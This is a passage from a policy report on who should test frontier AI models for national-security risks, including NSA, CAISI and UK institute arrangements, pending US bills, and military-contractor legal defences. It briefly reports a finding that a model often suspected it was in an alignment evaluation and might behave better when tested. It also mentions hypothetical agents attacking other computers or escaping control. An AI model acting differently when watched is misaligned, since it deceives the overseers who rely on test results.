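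These episodes show that the government can respond forcefully to a danger it perceives, a power METR and the British institute lack. But the response came from outside the testing system, so a developer can't tell which result would get its model blocked, and outsiders can't check whether a rival with the same result would get the same treatment. This gap is serious because the Pentagon has spent much of the year in court with one of the companies.

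The administration is less strict about what companies do between releases. The Associated Press reported that in September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

### How using a model might affect the test

The NSA both examines and uses frontier models, and it has reportedly deployed Anthropic's Mythos. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump directed national security agencies in June to form deeper partnerships with AI companies. The overlap between examining and using models varies by developer. According to OpenAI, its Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA in March, so the agency might have examined OpenAI's models then without being a customer.

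An agency that uses a model has a reason to test it leniently, since it wants the model. An NSA analyst who relies on a model to find flaws in foreign networks would not welcome a test result that led to its withdrawal. Regulatory capture is also a risk, because officials who work with a company's engineers every day may come to trust them too much.

The NSA has another motive that an ordinary customer lacks, because the skill it measures, breaking into computers, is one it needs for spying. A very capable model is both a danger to the public and a useful tool for the agency, and the 30-day period could give the agency a head start on the hospitals and banks that have to defend themselves. The order calls for limits on how agencies use a model they are testing, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework. There is reason to want to read them, because the agency kept quiet for a long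 time about the Windows flaw that was later used in the WannaCry attack.

A customer can also be too strict. The Pentagon could treat a model harshly because its developer had refused contract terms, and the result would look like caution. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* cites a Politico account of the debate before the order. Defense Secretary Hegseth was reportedly pressing for stricter controls on advanced models such as Mythos, while Trump's chief of staff wanted voluntary previews and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wanted little or no regulation. Hegseth's position is some evidence against the idea that a military buyer always protects its suppliers, but he was in a public fight with the maker of Mythos at the time, so it is hard to separate concern about the model from hostility to the company.

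### What only a security agency can bring

The NSA knows more than any private evaluator about how foreign governments break into computers. Outside testers can measure whether a model solves published hacking exercises, but the NSA can compare the model with real intruders' methods and judge whether it would give a hostile state something it lacks. Exercise scores are an unreliable guide to this, because a model that scores well may add nothing to what Chinese or Russian hackers can already do, while one with a mediocre score might have exactly the skill they are missing.

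The NSA also has cleared staff, secure buildings and experience guarding state secrets. Storing a model with its safeguards removed is dangerous because it could be stolen, and the NSA is better equipped to prevent that than a nonprofit with a few dozen employees. When a test reveals a weakness in widely used software, the agency can warn the people who need to know. A warning like its December call for new encryption would have carried less authority coming from METR.

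Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepts these arguments but still wants the results published. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he called the NSA's expertise "critical" and warned that foreign states might steal American models or tamper with their training data. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. His reasons were that open findings help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American companies about unsafe Chinese products.

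Budd's modest request would leave the benchmark classified and the NSA director in charge, and would give officials plenty of room to decide that publication is not possible. But it shows that testing can draw on an agency's expertise and still be open. The NSA could supply threat information and secure facilities while a civilian body ran the tests, reached the verdict and published a summary.

### The four tests, and the British comparison

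| | NSA under the order | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to 30 days with a covered model, if the developer offers it | Voluntary agreements with five companies, often including models without safeguards | Leading models before release, if the developer agrees |
| Independent budget and appointments | No: part of the Pentagon | No: part of the Commerce Department, with staff now reporting to the White House | Partly: a government body, but in a civilian science department |
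| Freedom to publish | No sign of any; the benchmark is classified | Paused in June, apart from one report on a Chinese model | Publishes findings on named models and withholds dangerous details |
| Duty to respond | None in the order, though the government has blocked models by other means | None | None |

The NSA has good access to the models and is largely independent of their developers, since it doesn't need their money. But it is part of the Defense Department, which is a customer of those developers. CAISI is a little further from the department, though both agencies now answer to the same small group of White House officials on AI. Congress and the public have no regular way to learn the results of either agency's tests.

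Britain's AI Security Institute works with an intelligence agency and still publishes findings. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This finding is awkward for Anthropic because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

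The main difference from the American arrangement is who has the final say. In Britain the intelligence agency contributes expertise, but a civilian department runs the institute and puts its name on the reports. The British institute also has more money, so it can hire more scientists and depends less on other agencies' staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year.

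The British institute's independence is limited, however. Its parent department has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in the hope of economic benefits, so the department has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them. The institute decides for itself what is too dangerous to release. It needs the developers' consent for access, and may come to need Washington's as well. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework could weaken one of the few bodies that test American models and publish their findings.

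### Contractor research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon choose several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess frontier models. This would add an outside check while leaving the decision with the security agencies. FFRDCs are nonprofits, usually run by a university or an independent institute, that work mainly for the government. Federal rules require them to act objectively, and their agreements restrict work for other clients.

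The federation names four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs): a MITRE center for national security engineering, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. An FFRDC would assess the model, and cleared officials would make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, works in a similar way, relying partly on outside assessments. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

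This would solve one problem well because the assessors, unlike ordinary auditors, would not depend on developers' fees and would gain nothing from a favorable verdict. It would also give a second group of experts a chance to notice an error in the NSA's benchmark.

The main client of these federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), however, would be the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would be checking its own sponsor's work. The Pentagon's research and engineering office is the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. Emil Michael, who runs that office, recommended Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. An FFRDC's scientists may still give unwelcome advice, and their long-term agreements protect them better than a short contract would. But the Pentagon would choose and pay them.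 The plan makes mistakes less likely, but government officials would control the release of any classified findings, so the results would be no more public.

It would help if a civilian agency or Congress chose the FFRDCs and paid for the assessments, and if the law required the FFRDCs to send their full findings to the congressional committees that oversee the NSA, along with a short public version.

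### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further than the order. In June he called for mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for government power to block or deter dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under a framework Anthropic (2026) published that month, developers would bring in external evaluators and disclose results, risks and incidents as they arise. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the same ideas, would have governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access.

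Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Its proposals would let the government block risky training as well as releases. The essay also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Evaluators inside a laboratory would see problems that a test just before release would miss, such as an agent attacking another company's computers during an internal experiment. With a legal right to be there, they also wouldn't need an invitation, and reliance on invitations is METR's weakest point.

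The value of this plan depends on who chooses the evaluators. Under the June framework, the developer engages them and could replace them the next year. Shared funding from governments and industry would reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators, but would not remove it if the companies paid most of the money. The framework also makes developers responsible for disclosure. If the developer also made the final decision on redactions, as Anthropic did with METR's report, readers could still miss the most informative evidence.

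Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it less demanding than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a license, so no public authority would check their competence or finances before a developer hired them. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This role for a court is easier to defend than the lack of licensing. Anthropic, which lost its newest products overnight in June, has good reason to want a judge involved, as would any developer under a government inclined to punish critics. But a judge might need weeks to understand a danger that could spread in days.

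### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill with a public text, in July. It grew out of a broader draft that the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the most serious bipartisan effort so far. According to the Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that draft would have written CAISI into law and let it license outside verifiers. The FRONTIER Act instead gives that licensing power to a new under secretary of commerce.

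The Act's duties grow with the size of the developer. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the two upper tiers, which count revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent |
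| Outside check | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own published safety framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier of whether the framework is good enough |
| What becomes public | The framework and a redacted audit report | The same |

The verifier could demand unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with review by a federal court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would make it harder to repeat the June action against Anthropic without giving reasons a judge could examine.

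Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer would hire the verifier, which could give the verifier a financial reason to overlook problems. The risk of losing its license would give it a reason to report them. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. GAO would also report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

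The bill does much less to protect verifiers' independence from the military. Its licensing rules require proof that a verifier is independent of the AI industry, but not of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, so a defense contractor with no AI business might qualify. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes licenses, so an administration could also pressure verifiers through that office. Developers could redact their public reports on new models for national security, among other reasons. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier would not have to consider what might go wrong when the military used the model lawfully.

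The bill's supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation like its reliance on specialists outside government, who can change their methods faster than Congress can rewrite technical standards. This approach is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it depends heavily on a market of verifiers that hardly exists yet. If only two or three organizations qualified, developers would have little choice of verifier, and the government would hesitate to revoke a verifier's license.

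The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and has been with House committees since July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will expire with this Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it. In September, Semafor judged that only a separate Senate effort by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, could pass before 2027. The three senators had not released a text, and Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats. In October, the market news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had paused the talks.

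Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Unlike the order and the FRONTIER Act, it would prevent developers from choosing their examiner or declining the test. The Energy Department also has classified laboratories and a large scientific staff. But it designs nuclear weapons and uses AI in its own research, so the bill would replace one examiner that has an interest in the models with another.

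## Legal exemptions and immunities for defense work

The law sometimes prevents regulators or courts from acting on a problem because it arose in work for the military. Some AI laws exempt military uses, and several court doctrines help defense contractors defeat lawsuits or let the government end them. Most of these protections depend on how the government uses a product or what it told the supplier to do, so they leave much of a contractor's work uncovered.

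### The EU exemption and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even when a private company makes or runs them.

The word "exclusively" means the Act still covers products with both military and civilian customers. A targeting system sold only to armies is exempt, but a developer that sells a chatbot to both an army and an insurance company has to make it comply. The phrase "in so far" limits the exemption to a product's military use. An army can use a civilian chatbot without following the Act, but the developer must still meet all the Act's requirements when serving civilian customers.

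Lawmakers explained the exemption in *Recital 24* of the EU's AI Act, part of the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and lawmakers considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The recital's later sentences make clear that the Act covers systems with both a military and a civilian purpose, and that anyone who puts a military system to civilian use should make sure it complies. The opening sentence might suggest a wider exemption because it omits the word "exclusively".

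The EU AI Act exempts national security but not ordinary public security, and the two are hard to separate. An agency that scans crowds for terrorists could describe its work as either, and the description might decide whether the Act applies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that this overlap could create legal uncertainty, as could the exemption's tension with earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. In 2020, for example, that court held in *Privacy International* that EU privacy law still applied when a government ordered telecommunications companies to hand over data for national security.

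The exemption in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI systems, while the Act's main duties for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. A model's maker must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

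Lawmakers seem to have left AI models out of the Act's military exemption on purpose, because a nearby paragraph on scientific research exempts "AI systems or AI models". A government could still argue that the Act does not cover a model built only for its own forces, because Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security.

### What California and New York concede to the federal government

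The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no general exemption for defense work, but it makes narrower concessions to the federal government, some of which could matter a great deal for classified work.

Much of SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so developers do not have to assess the risks of lawful Pentagon use. The exclusion would not cover the British or French military.

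Some duties still apply despite this exclusion. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or injury, whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model escaped its operators' control during a lawful military exercise and injured a soldier, the developer would normally have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office. The public might learn little, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office must omit from its annual summary anything that would compromise national security.

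Legislators added the exclusion by amendment, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Removing the audits probably weakened oversight more than the exclusion did, because the audits would also have covered developers' civilian work.

The exclusion also weakens the law's protection for whistleblowers. A safety employee who warns that a lawful military operation could cause a catastrophe cannot rely on the part of SB 53 that protects reports of catastrophic danger. SB 53 still protects employees who report violations of the act, and California's older whistleblower statute still protects the employees it covers. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities as well as to the state attorney general, which helps staff who cannot lawfully show classified material to a state official.

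A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect U.S. national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer decides for itself what is sensitive, without needing a federal official to agree. The attorney general could sue over an unjustified redaction, but would first have to suspect that it was unjustified.

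SB 53's most far-reaching concession is that where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal body's contract with a frontier developer, the contract prevails. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to reveal that a substantially modified version of its model exists, the developer would not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires for that version. It would still have to publish its general safety framework, because doing so would not break the contract.

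The word "strictly" should prevent a developer from claiming the exemption over a minor inconvenience. But the developer and the Pentagon write the contract, so they could create a conflict with the law by agreeing to a broad secrecy clause. The law does not require a developer to tell the state when it relies on the exemption, and state officials may lack the clearances to read the contract.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes a few important differences. A developer therefore can't assume that New York treats federal contracts or national security redactions exactly as California does. New York also has a different enforcer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance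 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the Act, and that both states' laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

### One model and three kinds of customer

Suppose a developer turns its frontier model into a tool that helps a French bank decide whom to lend to. It then tunes the model to analyze intelligence for a defense ministry. Finally, it offers a single product to both customers.

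| | Bank only | Defense ministry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on the product | Apply; a credit-scoring tool is "high-risk", so it needs risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | None | Apply to the product, but not to the ministry's military use of it |
| EU duties on the underlying model | Apply | Continue if the developer also sells the model to civilians in the EU; unclear if the ministry is the only customer | Apply |
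| SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | The same for a foreign ministry; for the Pentagon, the exclusion and the contract clause also apply | The same duties; any concessions cover only the Pentagon's part |

The legal duties on the underlying model usually still apply, because a frontier developer is unlikely to train a model from scratch for a single army. But tests done under those duties may miss a danger introduced by tuning the model for military use. If a defense ministry wanted a version that seldom refused requests, testing the version sold to a bank would show little about how the military one behaved. The developer might also argue that heavy tuning had produced a new model with only a military customer, so the duties did not apply to it.

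The EU AI Act generally does not apply to a model that the Pentagon buys and uses outside Europe. For the agreements signed since 2025, the Act is useful mainly because it can require developers to test and document models they also sell to Europeans.

### The contractor defense

People injured by a military product can sometimes sue its maker, even though soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries suffered in service. These lawsuits can reveal facts that neither the military nor the maker wanted to publish.

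In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not escape. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, because water pressure made a hatch that opened outward useless. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. The case led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which five of the nine justices held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

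1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia explained in the majority opinion that designing a weapon involves choices between safety and combat effectiveness. Congress had already barred people from suing the government over such choices. If they could sue the contractor instead, Scalia reasoned, the contractor would raise its prices and the government would end up paying. Without the third condition, a contractor might hide dangers because a warning could lose it the contract.

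Scalia also set limits on this immunity. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer can be liable for that design. If the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it, a state can still require a safety feature.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or could not have recognized it. He added that contractors had repeatedly asked Congress for such a defense without getting one. The approval condition depends heavily on how carefully the buyer examined the design, and a buyer that relies on its supplier's expertise may approve features it does not understand.

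The U.S. Supreme Court limited the defense in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* in April 2026. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, employed a man who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he carried out a suicide bombing there that killed five people and wounded seventeen. The Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

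Lower courts had dismissed the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. Fluor had allegedly disobeyed its instructions.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state judges and juries should not assess security in a war zone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), he was concerned that such suits could force the military to disclose sensitive documents, take service members away from their duties and discourage companies from supporting combat operations. These concerns are real, but the majority's approach still protects decisions the military itself made.

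In *Hencely*, Justice Thomas wrote that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any other private company. He cited a wartime case in which Pennsylvania enforced its milk prices against a company supplying soldiers on a military base. Under *Boyle*, a federal contract overrides a conflicting state law only if a significant federal interest is also at stake. California's SB 53 gives way to any federal contract term that strictly conflicts with it, whether or not the term serves such an interest, so the state seems to have conceded more than it had to.

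### Derivative immunity after GEO Group

A related defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away about 95 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had done what it was told.

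Contractors often described this protection as "derivative sovereign immunity", as if they shared the government's immunity from lawsuits. Whether it is an immunity or an ordinary defense matters because an immunity can end a case before trial, while a defense only helps a company win it. A company can also usually appeal at once if a trial judge rejects its immunity claim.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broader view in *GEO Group v. Menocal* in February 2026. GEO ran an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees alleged that it had made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of penalties including solitary confinement, and had paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO replied that its government contract authorized these policies, but the trial judge found that the company had developed them itself.

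Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* provides a defense to liability but does not spare a contractor from trial. It applies only if the contractor acted under lawful authorization and stayed within its terms, so it can never protect unlawful conduct. A contractor that loses on this defense must wait until after trial to appeal, so it may have to produce documents and witnesses first. *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Govt Contractor Litigation* notes that the Court did not decide whether contractors can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from some lawsuits and allows an early appeal.

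### State secrets

The government can also keep evidence out of a case by invoking the state secrets privilege. Only the government can invoke it, not a contractor. The head of the relevant department must make the claim after personally considering the matter. A judge decides whether to accept the claim, but usually gives great weight to the department's view of the danger of disclosure.

The Supreme Court established the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment, and the Court let the government withhold the accident report from their widows. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. A later court refused to reopen the case. The privilege protects real secrets, but *Reynolds*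 shows that it can also hide negligence when judges rule without reading the evidence.

The state secrets privilege can end a whole lawsuit. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened and asked for dismissal, and in 2010 a federal appeals court agreed, six to five. The majority accepted that the men might be able to prove their case without secret evidence, but concluded that Jeppesen could not defend itself without an unjustifiable risk of revealing secrets. The majority suggested that the government could compensate the men or that Congress could investigate, though neither was required to.

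The privilege can hurt contractors too. In the dispute over the canceled A-12 aircraft, the two manufacturers argued in their defense that the Navy had withheld knowledge about stealth technology that they needed to finish the job. The government replied that litigating this defense would expose military secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that if secrecy prevents a court from deciding a plausible defense, neither side can get relief on the claims that depend on that defense.

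Scalia, who also wrote this opinion, reasoned that both sides knew the risk when they signed a contract for secret work. The ruling stops the government from collecting money from a company after using secrecy to block its defense. But it also leaves each side with the money it held when the suit began, and no court decides who was at fault. A classified dispute over a failed AI model could end the same way, and other customers would then have to guess whether the developer or the Pentagon had caused the failure.

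### How Congress protected the telephone companies

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without the usual court orders, and telephone companies helped. Newspapers revealed parts of the program in 2005 and 2006. Customers then filed dozens of lawsuits, including *Hepting v. AT&T*, which drew on documents from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had seen a secret room in a company building in San Francisco.

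In July 2006, federal judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the AT&T case on state secrets grounds, partly because the government and the company had already disclosed so much. *Yearsley* would have been a doubtful defense because the customers claimed the government had no lawful authority for the program.

Congress ended the suits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The Act required courts to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified that one of several conditions held. One condition covered help with the president's program between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, if officials had told the company in writing that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. Another applied if the company had not helped at all. The attorney general could keep the basis for the certification secret, and judges could check only whether substantial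 evidence supported the certification.

Supporters on the Senate intelligence committee argued that the companies had acted in good faith on official assurances. They also feared that companies facing years of litigation would refuse to help in a future emergency. Opponents, including Senator Chris Dodd, objected that no court would rule on whether the companies had broken the law. Dodd's amendment to remove the immunity failed 66 to 32. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

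Supporters of the immunity had a reasonable argument that it was fair, since a telephone company cannot easily check a secret legal opinion. The immunity did not protect the government, and the same Act ordered several inspectors general to review the program. They published an unclassified summary in 2009. But that review came from inside the executive branch, whereas a trial would have let outsiders question the companies and officials under oath. A separate suit against the government ended in 2022 without a final ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

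### Which protections could cover a general-purpose model

The Supreme Court developed its contractor defenses in cases about river dikes, a helicopter, a military base and a detention center. Courts have not settled how these defenses would apply to an AI model, but the reasoning in those cases supports them more strongly for some uses than for others.

| Protection | Standard commercial model | Model changed for the Pentagon |
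|---|---|---|
| *Boyle* | Unlikely, because it resembles a stock helicopter | Possible if the harm came from a feature the Pentagon specified |
| *Yearsley* | Unlikely, because the government did not direct its design | Possible for work that staff did exactly as lawfully ordered |
| State secrets | Possible if the evidence is secret | The same |
| 2008 immunity | Only for certain help with surveillance | The same |

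The first condition in *Boyle* is the hardest for a developer to meet because no document specifies every answer a model will give, and even the developer cannot fully predict those answers. A helicopter's drawings, by contrast, show which way the hatch opens.

A contract term requiring few refusals, like the disputed one in OpenAI's Pentagon papers, would be a difficult case. If the model helped with an operation it should have questioned and someone died, the developer could argue that the Pentagon had ordered the feature that caused the harm. The victim's family could reply that the Pentagon had specified only a result, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, and left the developer to decide how to achieve it safely. The family's argument looks stronger if a safer design would also have met the target.

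An "any lawful use" clause alone would give a developer little help because it permits the military to use the model in many ways but doesn't tell the developer how to build it. OpenAI's engineers in military units might have a better defense under *Yearsley* for specific tasks that officers ordered, but *Yearsley* would not protect them if the order was illegal. After *Hencely*, they could not rely merely on having worked under military command.

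Under *Boyle*'s duty to warn, a developer strengthens its own legal position by telling the Pentagon about a known flaw, which supports the hopeful view that the military can oversee developers. But the warning can stay classified, and it may then help the developer defeat a suit by someone the flaw injured. This can make it harder for the public to learn about the flaw in court.

The state secrets privilege could have the widest reach, since it depends on the evidence and not on the model's design. A suit over an ordinary commercial model could fail if the military had used the model in a secret operation, though a judge would still have to find that the secrets were real. Because the government controls the privilege, it could also make a developer more dependent on the government. Officials might intervene for a company they want to keep as a supplier but not for one that has fallen out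 with them.

The 2008 immunity is the least relevant to accidents because it would not cover harm from a model's own mistakes. Its protection for the president's program covers only help given up to January 2007, but other parts still protect companies that help with surveillance under court orders and certain official directives. A developer that handed over users' conversations under such an order might qualify if it legally counted as a communications provider.

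Congress could create a broader protection for military AI. It has shielded contractors in the atomic weapons testing program from lawsuits, and the Congressional Research Service lists similar legislation for combat contractors among the possible responses to *Hencely*. Congress could also leave the matter to the courts, or limit any new protection to contractors that followed specific government commands. That limit would give a developer a reason to get the Pentagon's instructions in writing, which would at least create a record that an inspector general or a cleared committee could examine.

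## Nuclear weapons and power: separating the overseer from the program

The longest American experience of overseeing secret, dangerous work by private contractors is in the nuclear program. Congress first made one agency responsible for both running the program and keeping it safe. In 1974 it separated these roles for civilian nuclear power, but the agency that ran the weapons plants remained responsible for their safety.

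### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear work, which was then mostly military and secret. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC therefore made weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs were incompatible within a single agency, and that the AEC gradually damaged its credibility on safety by giving priority to weapons and promotion.

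The conflict became public in 1956. That January, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex new design, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to grant the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony in August.

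Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, but only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit, with Murray dissenting. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but argued that waiting "might delay a very important program".

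The majority could point out that the utilities still had to resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. But by then they would have spent heavily on building it, and the AEC would have found it much harder to refuse permission. In October 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt and the building contained the radiation, so the accident gave some support to both the experts' caution and the AEC's confidence.

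After the dispute over the permit, the Joint Committee's staff studied whether a separate agency should regulate reactors and advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Supporters of having the NSA test AI models, which it also buys, make a similar argument about scarce expertise.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, settled for more openness. His amendments wrote the expert panel into law, made its reports on reactor applications public and required public hearings. The AEC disliked them all, but Anderson had attached them to a bill that the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and the bill added $500 million of government cover. It passed in August 1957. Congress could make a similar trade with AI developers if they ever asked for special protection from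 lawsuits.

### The cooling tests of 1970 and 1971

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 megawatts or more, although operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent.

Larger reactors also undermined engineers' old assumption that the containment building would hold in the radiation from even a severe accident. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might fail if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling system did not work. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested thoroughly. The AEC nevertheless moved money from emergency cooling research to breeder reactor development, despite complaints from its expert panel and its own regulators.

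In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site electrically heated a simulated reactor core, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency coolant from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how an accident would unfold. They did not show that real emergency cooling systems would fail, because the simulated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and had different cooling channels.

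The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. It was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program at the time, and utilities were pressing for faster licenses. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, hoping to settle the matter quietly. But news of the tests got out, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier, attacked the rules as vague. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings and afterward made small but important changes to the rules.

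Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the agency that replaced the AEC as regulator, report that the AEC's regulators took the tests seriously and used cautious assumptions. In their view, the AEC made its critics' accusations easier to believe by acting hastily to protect public confidence.

### What the 1974 split changed

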